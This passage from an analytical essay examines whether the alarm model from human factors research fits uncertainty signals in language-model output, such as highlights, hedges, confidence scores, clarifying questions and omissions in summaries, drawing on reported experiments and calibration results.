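The experiment offers less evidence about reliance. Among people whose first search covered the whole second comparison, 5 of 24 with shading asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without it, so shading didn't make people check less when nothing was red. But the figures in that comparison were right, and many participants had probably not yet seen a red one, so the experiment didn't test what people do with a wrong figure that isn't highlighted.

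*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* reports a 2023 experiment that included errors without highlights. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short AI-written programs, one without highlights and two with different kinds of highlights. One kind marked the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model had given the lowest probability. The other marked the tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed.

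| Tokens that programmers left unchanged | With highlights | Same tokens, no highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as improbable | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Marked as often changed | 35.3% | 53.5% |

Programmers largely ignored the highlights on improbable tokens, which often fell on correct code, and one called them noise. A token can be improbable because there were several correct ways to write the code. Compliance with the other highlights was strong, at about 18 percentage points.

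For reliance, the paper compares the unmarked tokens in the second kind of program, of which programmers left 87.1% unchanged, with all the tokens in programs without highlights, of which they left 79.3%. That looks like reliance, but the second figure includes the tokens that programmers usually change. The published averages imply that marked tokens made up about 23% of the code. The remaining tokens must then have survived at a rate of about

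$$\frac{79.3-0.23\times 53.5}{0.77}\approx 87\%$$

even without highlights. On this estimate, the highlights had almost no effect on how often programmers changed unmarked code. This doesn't prove that they read it just as carefully. In one program, deleting the single marked character was enough to pass the tests but left a rare error. Three of the nine programmers with that highlight submitted the faulty version, about the same share as the others, but they took less time over it. With so few people, this is only a hint of reliance.

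Villavicencio and colleagues compared levels of detail in uncertainty information. Their 192 participants judged eight medical answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw individual words shaded, with darker shading for less certain words.

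Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, and accuracy didn't improve. Compliance with the shading alone would have lowered agreement, so the unshaded words may have reassured people. The experiment recorded only whether people agreed with the whole answer, so it can't show how they treated shaded and unshaded words separately.

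Scores for each step didn't change agreement, but participants clicked links for 31.8% of answers instead of 55.7% and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a substitute for checking. The single score had no detectable effect on agreement or checking, though it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. All the scores were the model's own estimates, which are often too high.

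### Warnings with several levels

A system with only flags and silence treats a claim just above its threshold like one far above it. An alarm with several levels, which human factors researchers call a likelihood alarm, gives each level its own PPV. Suppose ten answers like the one above contain 100 claims, 30 of them false, and the system divides its 40 highlights into two colors:

| | Claims | False claims | Share false |
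|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Yellow | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| No highlight | 60 | 10 | 17% |

A reader with time to check 15 claims finds 12 errors by checking the red ones. If all the highlights were one color, 15 chosen at random would contain 7.5 errors on average. Using different colors might also keep people from ignoring the strongest warnings, since participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments who couldn't check alarms acted on more of them when a larger share of the alarms were correct.

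The example also shows why this is only a partial solution. The colors distinguish only among flagged claims, so claims without a highlight are as likely to be false as before. To make silence more informative, the system would have to distinguish among the unmarked claims too, for example by labeling those it has compared with a source, just as "TRUE" stamps distinguish among headlines that carry no warning.

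A test of a medical question-answering system suggests that graded warnings are feasible. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) ran the system in four setups and had an automatic verifier flag possible errors. An audit of 160 flagged items confirmed 59 as hallucinations, a PPV of 37%. The PPV was 56% for the 55 items flagged in all four setups, 35% for those flagged in three, 23% for those flagged in two, and 26% for the 50 flagged in only one. With samples this small, the data support two warning levels better than four. The audit covered only flagged items, so it gives no NPV.

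Two-thirds of the confirmed errors were wrong numerical thresholds or changes to the strength or logic of a recommendation. A reader is unlikely to notice errors like these without a flag.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A confidence number on every answer is a graded warning, but it helps only if the number is accurate. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested the accuracy of confidence expressed in numbers and in words. They trained a small model on human ratings to convert hedges into scores from 0 to 100.

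Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. The standard measure of error sorts n answers into groups B₁ to B_M by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 40 right, its calibration error is 50 percentage points. A second property is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Random scores would give 50%. A model can separate answers well and still be badly calibrated, much as a good detector can have a badly placed threshold.

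The table gives results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

| | Calibration error | Right answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary question | 47 points | 50% |
| GPT-5, told to hedge when unsure | 47 points | 53% |
| GPT-5, asked for a number | 43 points | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ordinary question | 54 points | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hedge when unsure | 20 points | 82% |
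| Claude Sonnet 4, asked for a number | 49 points | 49% |

When GPT-5 was asked questions in the ordinary way, its wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a lack of hedging was no evidence that an answer was right. Instructing the models to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 greatly but GPT-5 hardly at all. Calibration errors were smaller on easier questions. For example, GPT-5 mini's error when asked in the ordinary way was 48 points on SimpleQA and 25 on a set where it got nearly 60% right. These figures date from September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer models that may do better, and some current models are much better at abstaining when they should.

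When a model seldom hedges, the absence of a hedge can be a very unreliable sign that an answer is correct. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged answer was wrong, so were about 64% of the unhedged ones. The paper's own tests of five commercial models found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases, the models were less accurate when they sounded confident than when they sounded doubtful.

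### Whether readers take the words as meant

Even an accurate hedge can mislead if readers take it to mean something else. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. In one study they cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Tao and colleagues note that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is..." to mean either 30% or 70% confidence.

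In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, the same bilingual people were more willing to use a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, also hedged more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do. A developer who found that hedges made English speakers cautious, and expected the same in Japanese, would therefore overestimate their effect.

Readers also disagree about why a model hedges. Of the 186 people in Kim and colleagues' study who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had trouble answering the question, which is a reason to check its answer. A few thought the system was avoiding blame or following rules about medical advice. To those readers, a hedge would be no more evidence of an error than a policy refusal.

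Numbers express uncertainty less ambiguously than words, but they can suggest more precision than a model has, and people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. Some of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants complained that they didn't know where the scores came from. Others complained that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers, and became less willing to base decisions on them.

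## Where generated text does not fit the alarm model

The alarm model rests on six premises, and Meyer's carburetor warning meets all of them:

1. There are two possible messages. The light is on or off.
2. Silence is a distinct event. The pilot can see that the light is off.
3. The hazard exists apart from the system. Ice forms whether or not the plane has a sensor.
4. The person could judge the case unaided. The pilot can listen to the engine.
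5. A flag carries no argument. A light offers no reasons that might win the pilot over.
6. Error rates are stable. The sensor is about as accurate next month as it is today.

Text written by a language model can break every one of these. Suppose a manager asks a model for a one-page summary of an 80-page supply contract and reads only the summary before signing. Three details matter:

- The supplier's liability "appears to be capped at one year's fees, though the wording is unclear."
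- The notice period for ending the contract is 30 days in the summary, with no hedge. The contract requires 90.
- The summary has nothing about a clause that renews the contract for two years at a time unless the company cancels.

### One summary, many claims

The hedge on the liability cap is an ordinary flag. It marks one claim and not others, the manager can comply by looking up the clause, and a researcher can count how often hedged claims are wrong.

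The false notice period counts as a miss only if each claim in the summary is a separate case. If the whole summary is one case, the hedge on the liability cap flags all of it, including the false notice period.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares automatic methods that split a long answer into sentences or claims and score the uncertainty of each, for example by turning a claim into a question and checking whether the model answers it consistently. In its comparison, scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which makes sense because one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one.

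The repair works for facts but less well for a remark such as "the terms are broadly favorable," because what counts as favorable may depend on what the manager wants. Readers may also divide the text differently than the software does. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that people can accept the general direction of an answer while doubting a particular figure in it.

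A system can also respond to doubt without sending either message. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them. The manager would then read that either side can end the contract by giving notice. This replaces a false claim with a true but incomplete one, and the manager can't tell that the software dropped a doubtful number.

### Clarifying questions

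Some assistants ask clarifying questions before they answer, such as whether the manager cares more about price or flexibility. These questions are neither warnings that something is wrong nor silence.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how an assistant's clarifying questions affect the reader. Its 180 participants each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with an assistant that either answered at once or first asked two questions about their preferences. Each answer had a paragraph on each of three parts of the decision. Two of the three answers each participant received broke a stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the brief allowed only one week. Participants could use the answer unchanged or ask for changes.

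| | Answer at once | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They also named the error less often in their requests for changes (23% against 37%). These results are the opposite of what we would expect if people took a question as a sign that the assistant was unsure about a topic and checked that topic more carefully. The group that got no questions accepted 39%, which is close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance was for errors on topics the assistant had asked about. Participants' ratings of their general trust in the assistant did not differ between the groups.

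Some of the extra acceptance may be sensible, because the assistant tailored its answers to the preferences participants had just given, which made those answers more useful apart from the error. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked for preferences from the effect of getting a tailored answer.

The best way to fit clarifying questions into the alarm model is to treat each one as an all-clear for its topic. This describes how users behave, but an alarm's all-clear gives the result of a check, which a question about preferences does not. Users therefore can't apply Meyer's rule to decide how much to relax after answering one.

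### Omissions

The renewal clause missing from the contract summary does not fit the alarm model. The summary has no claim about renewal to flag or leave unflagged, and no visible gap where the claim should be. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which presents a method for detecting omissions, notes that a missing fact leaves no passage to verify. An omission also isn't an error in itself, because a summary has to leave out most of the contract.

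Omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements in 147 AI summaries of patient charts. In another review, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

Automated checkers also miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested language models that compare a medical note with the transcript of the consultation. The models had to pick out the flawed note from a pair in which one was sound and the other had a single planted flaw, so guessing would score 50%. Eight versions of the checker chose correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered statement, and 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact.

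Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped. Each fact in the source then counts as a case. Fox and colleagues tried two versions of this, a pipeline of several steps and a single long prompt. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that 30% of notes lack something important.

| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 24.6% | 36.9% |
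| Complete notes that it flags | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| PPV | 80% | 72% |
| Chance of an omission when it stays silent | 25% | 22% |

A flag from either version is well worth acting on. When either version stays silent, the chance of an omission falls only from 30% to between 22% and 25%, so the repair gives people a reason to comply with flags but almost no reason to rely on silence. Both versions also fail when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note.

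Someone also has to decide which facts matter. When two language models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. Agreement between models improved a lot when they used a written rubric.

Contracts are an easier case, because lawyers already know most of the clauses to look for. In *ContractEval*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 19 models 102 real contracts and asked about 41 types of clause, including renewal terms. The model had to quote the clause or answer "no related clause," so omitting a clause meant giving an explicit all-clear.

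When a contract contained the clause in question, the four commercial models denied it 1.1% to 7.2% of the time, and one small open model did so 30.6% of the time. About 30% of the questions asked about a clause that was in the contract. The published scores imply that roughly 96% of GPT-4.1's all-clears were right, so an all-clear from that model cut the chance that a clause existed from 30% to about 4%. A manager can use an all-clear that reliable, although GPT-4.1 still denied nearly one real clause per contract.

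The usual threshold tradeoff applies. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reported the fewest clauses as missing, but by the same calculation it quoted some text for nearly half of the clauses that were actually absent, compared with a fifth for GPT-4.1. These models came out in mid-2025, and models have improved since. The remaining weakness is that the answers cover only the clauses on the list, so they still won't tell a reader that the contract has an unusual clause nobody thought to ask about.

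### Errors that the system creates

The model introduced the false 30-day notice period, whereas ice forms whether or not a sensor is present. This makes the unaided baseline harder to define. A manager without the model's hedges might still have the summary, including the false claim, or might have only the contract, which doesn't contain it.

An experiment can compare a hedged contract summary with an unhedged one to measure the effect of the hedges, and compare either with the contract alone to measure whether the summary is useful. Kim and colleagues made both kinds of comparison in their study of hedged medical answers.

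A second complication is that the base rate of bad cases depends on the developer. In the earlier example, a model got 30% of its answers wrong, and 56% of its hedged answers were wrong. If the developer cuts the errors to 5% of answers and the model hedges as before, only 14% of its hedged answers will be wrong. The manager would see more false alarms even though the summaries had improved, and could easily conclude that the tool had got worse. The alarm model handles this correctly as long as someone remeasures the PPV after each change.

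### Readers who can't judge, or don't

A pilot can weigh an alarm against their own evidence instead of simply obeying it. Many people use a summary because they lack such evidence. A manager reading a contract summary may not know contract law, or may not be able to read the language the contract is in. Their unaided judgment is then a guess, and the best response to each claim depends only on the system's error rates and the consequences of a mistake.

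Some people could judge a generated text but choose not to. *Demo* (2025), a paper on making terms of service easier to understand, cites a study in which 86% of users spent less than a minute reading the terms and 93% accepted terms that contained deliberately unreasonable clauses. A summary that omits a clause may not leave these readers worse off, because they wouldn't have seen the clause anyway.

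A better measure for both groups is whether they check, which depends on how easy checking is. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In their example, if an AI says only that a maze has a route out, people must trust it or solve the maze themselves, but if it draws the route, they can check it in a few seconds. A link from the notice period to clause 14 would expose the error in the same way. But a drawn route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no other way out, and a claim missing from the summary has no link to follow.

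Expert readers can sometimes notice omissions in generated text. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The physicians saw a draft with every message, so the study can't show what they would have left out of replies they wrote themselves.

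### Flags with reasons

A language model can include a reason with its flag, whereas a pilot can judge a warning light only by how often it is right and how the engine sounds. Suppose the summary also warns that the confidentiality clause "may be unenforceable because it has no end date." A manager with no legal training can't assess the argument and might hold up a sound deal because of it. Compliance then depends on how persuasive the reason is as well as how often the flags are right.

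The evidence on persuasion comes from studies of answers, not flags, so applying it to flags is an inference. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people accept more of a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they came with sources or when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. Fluent comments from AI code reviewers raise the same problem.

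Meyer and Kuchar's formula can treat the reason a model gives for a flag as part of the person's own evidence. Suppose half of the model's flags on contract clauses are false. A manager who takes a good argument as four-to-one evidence will be 80% sure that the clause is bad. But if the model writes equally good arguments for its false flags, the argument is not evidence, and the manager should stay at 50%. A quotation from the contract is different, because the manager can look it up.

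An explanation helps when the reader can check it. Fok and Weld list 29 tests of AI explanations in decision tasks. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together beat either one alone. In 21 of the others they didn't, and in the remaining three they did equally well without the explanations.

### Error rates that don't hold still

An alarm's PPV and NPV are useful only if they still hold for the next case. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three commercial products that draft medical notes, reports that the cutoffs for Fox and colleagues' two omission checkers did not carry over from the benchmark to the products' notes. Anyone using the checkers would have to set the cutoffs again on their own notes.

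Error rates also differ within one document. In Liu and colleagues' test, models did much worse on rare and long types of clause than on common ones. A manager who has checked the payment dates in ten summaries and found them correct therefore knows little about whether the eleventh summary is correct about indemnities.

The fix is to audit each type of claim separately and repeat the audits whenever the model changes. The smallest audit in the payments example used 300 checks, so auditing 41 types of clause at that size would take 12,300. A law firm that reviews thousands of similar contracts could do that many, but the manager with one contract couldn't. A general chatbot has no fixed list of question types to audit.

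### Other ways to measure reliance

Researchers who study AI advice mostly use frameworks that need no alarm. All of them use "reliance" in the wide sense of accepting advice.

The most common alternative measure is appropriate reliance, which holds that people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice. It handles a plain false claim better than the alarm model does because nobody has to decide whether the claim counts as silence. If the manager believes the false 30-day claim, that is over-reliance. The measure also covers whether people accept right advice, so it can show when a fix merely makes them more suspicious. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which three interventions each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but mostly failed to improve appropriate reliance.

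The alarm model fits generated text poorly because a summary is usually right in some places and wrong in others. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* proposes tracking how much of an AI's draft remains in the final version, how this changes over a conversation, and whether the person achieved what they wanted.

Fok and Weld object that this standard makes the grade depend on luck. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person is sensible to take the AI's advice, but if the AI happens to be wrong that time, the measure counts it as over-reliance. They prefer "strategy-graded" reliance, which is appropriate when the person accepts advice from an AI they should expect to outperform them. This suits the manager who can't judge a contract alone, but it requires a fair estimate of both error rates, which vary from claim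 to claim in generated text.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put this on a scale of gains and losses. They define reliance as

$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right]$$

Here a is the final decision, y^AI is the AI's recommendation and y^H is what the person would have decided alone. The measure skips the cases in which the two agree. It then splits the person's shortfall into two parts:

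$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{R - R_\varnothing} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{R - R_\varnothing}$$

R is the best expected score a person could get by choosing between the AI's answer and their own in each case, and R_∅ is the score from always choosing whichever is better overall. B is the person's actual score. R^m is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does.

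Suppose the manager has read the contract after all and disagrees with the summary on four points.

| Point | Chance the summary is right | Chance the manager is right |
|---|---|---|
| Payment date | .9 | .1 |
| Late fee | .8 | .2 |
| Notice period | .4 | .6 |
| Liability cap | .3 | .7 |

The best plan is to follow the summary on the payment date and the late fee, which gives an expected 3.0 right decisions. Always following the summary gives 2.4, so good judgment can add at most 0.6. A manager who always follows the summary loses all 0.6 by relying too much. A manager who follows it on the payment date and the notice period has no reliance loss, because two is the right number of times to follow it. But this plan gives only 2.2 right decisions, so the discrimination loss is 0.8, or 133% of the 0.6.

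Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people accept too much of it. People did accept too much, but this barely hurt their performance. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to be more skeptical would hardly have helped. The alarm model can similarly separate a person's cutoff from their ability to tell cases apart, but Guo and colleagues' measure applies to any recommendation. The measure assumes that the person can form their own judgment, so it fails for the manager who can't read the contract.

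None of these measures suits a question without a right answer, such as whether the company should sign at all. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes testing the model instead of the person. Its "reliance certificate" tests the model's behavior at four levels, the last of which examines whether a preference extends to broader or related situations. The result describes how far a user is justified in acting on the recommendation.

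### The case for keeping the alarm model

A defender of the alarm model can reply that these frameworks all apply only after the AI has given advice. Raees and Papangelis set out eight cases, according to whether the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision are right or wrong, but none covers an AI that gave no advice. Guo and colleagues' γ applies only when the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own. A manager who signs without knowing about the renewal clause has not accepted wrong advice, rejected right advice or disagreed with a recommendation, so none of these measures captures the omission.

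Meyer's question still applies: what did the manager do about the parts of the contract that the summary didn't mention, and what would they have done without a summary? An experiment could answer this by giving one group only the contract and another group the contract with a summary that omits the renewal clause. If 40% of the first group found the clause and 10% of the second did, the incomplete summary would have lowered the share who found it by 30 percentage points. The experiment doesn't require a flag, a threshold or a visible gap in the text.

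The reply is persuasive about how people behave but less so about how they should. Without a list of the clauses that matter, nobody can calculate a summary's negative predictive value, so Meyer's formula can't show whether the second group relied too much. A rival account could also accommodate the point by treating each omitted clause as a recommendation to ignore that clause. Guo and colleagues' measure would then cover omissions, but only by borrowing the alarm model's idea that silence is a message.

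The table sorts AI outputs by how well the model describes them as people now meet them, before any repair.

| Output | Fit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud alert on a payment | Fits | The bank can list the payments with and without alerts |
| Highlight or hedge on some claims in an answer | Fits | Claims with and without a warning appear side by side |
| "No related clause" in reply to a set question | Fits | The all-clear is explicit, and an auditor can check it |
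| Plain false claim in a long answer | In part | It is a miss only if each claim is a case |
| AI comment on code | In part | The reason may persuade, and silence on a line differs from silence on a whole change |
| Deferral to a person | In part | It asks for attention without suggesting an answer |
| Abstention | In part | It flags one question, but people seem to infer little from it about other answers |
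| Confidence number on every answer | In part | It works as a graded warning with no silence |
| Disclaimer that never goes away | Doesn't fit | It can't separate good answers from bad ones |
| Policy refusal | Doesn't fit | It isn't evidence about accuracy |
| Clarifying question | Doesn't fit | It reports no check, though people relax after answering it |
| Claim made vaguer to avoid an error | Doesn't fit | The reader can't see that the system had a doubt |
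| Advice with no right answer | Doesn't fit | No case is good or bad |
| Clause left out of a summary | Doesn't fit | Nothing marks the omission |
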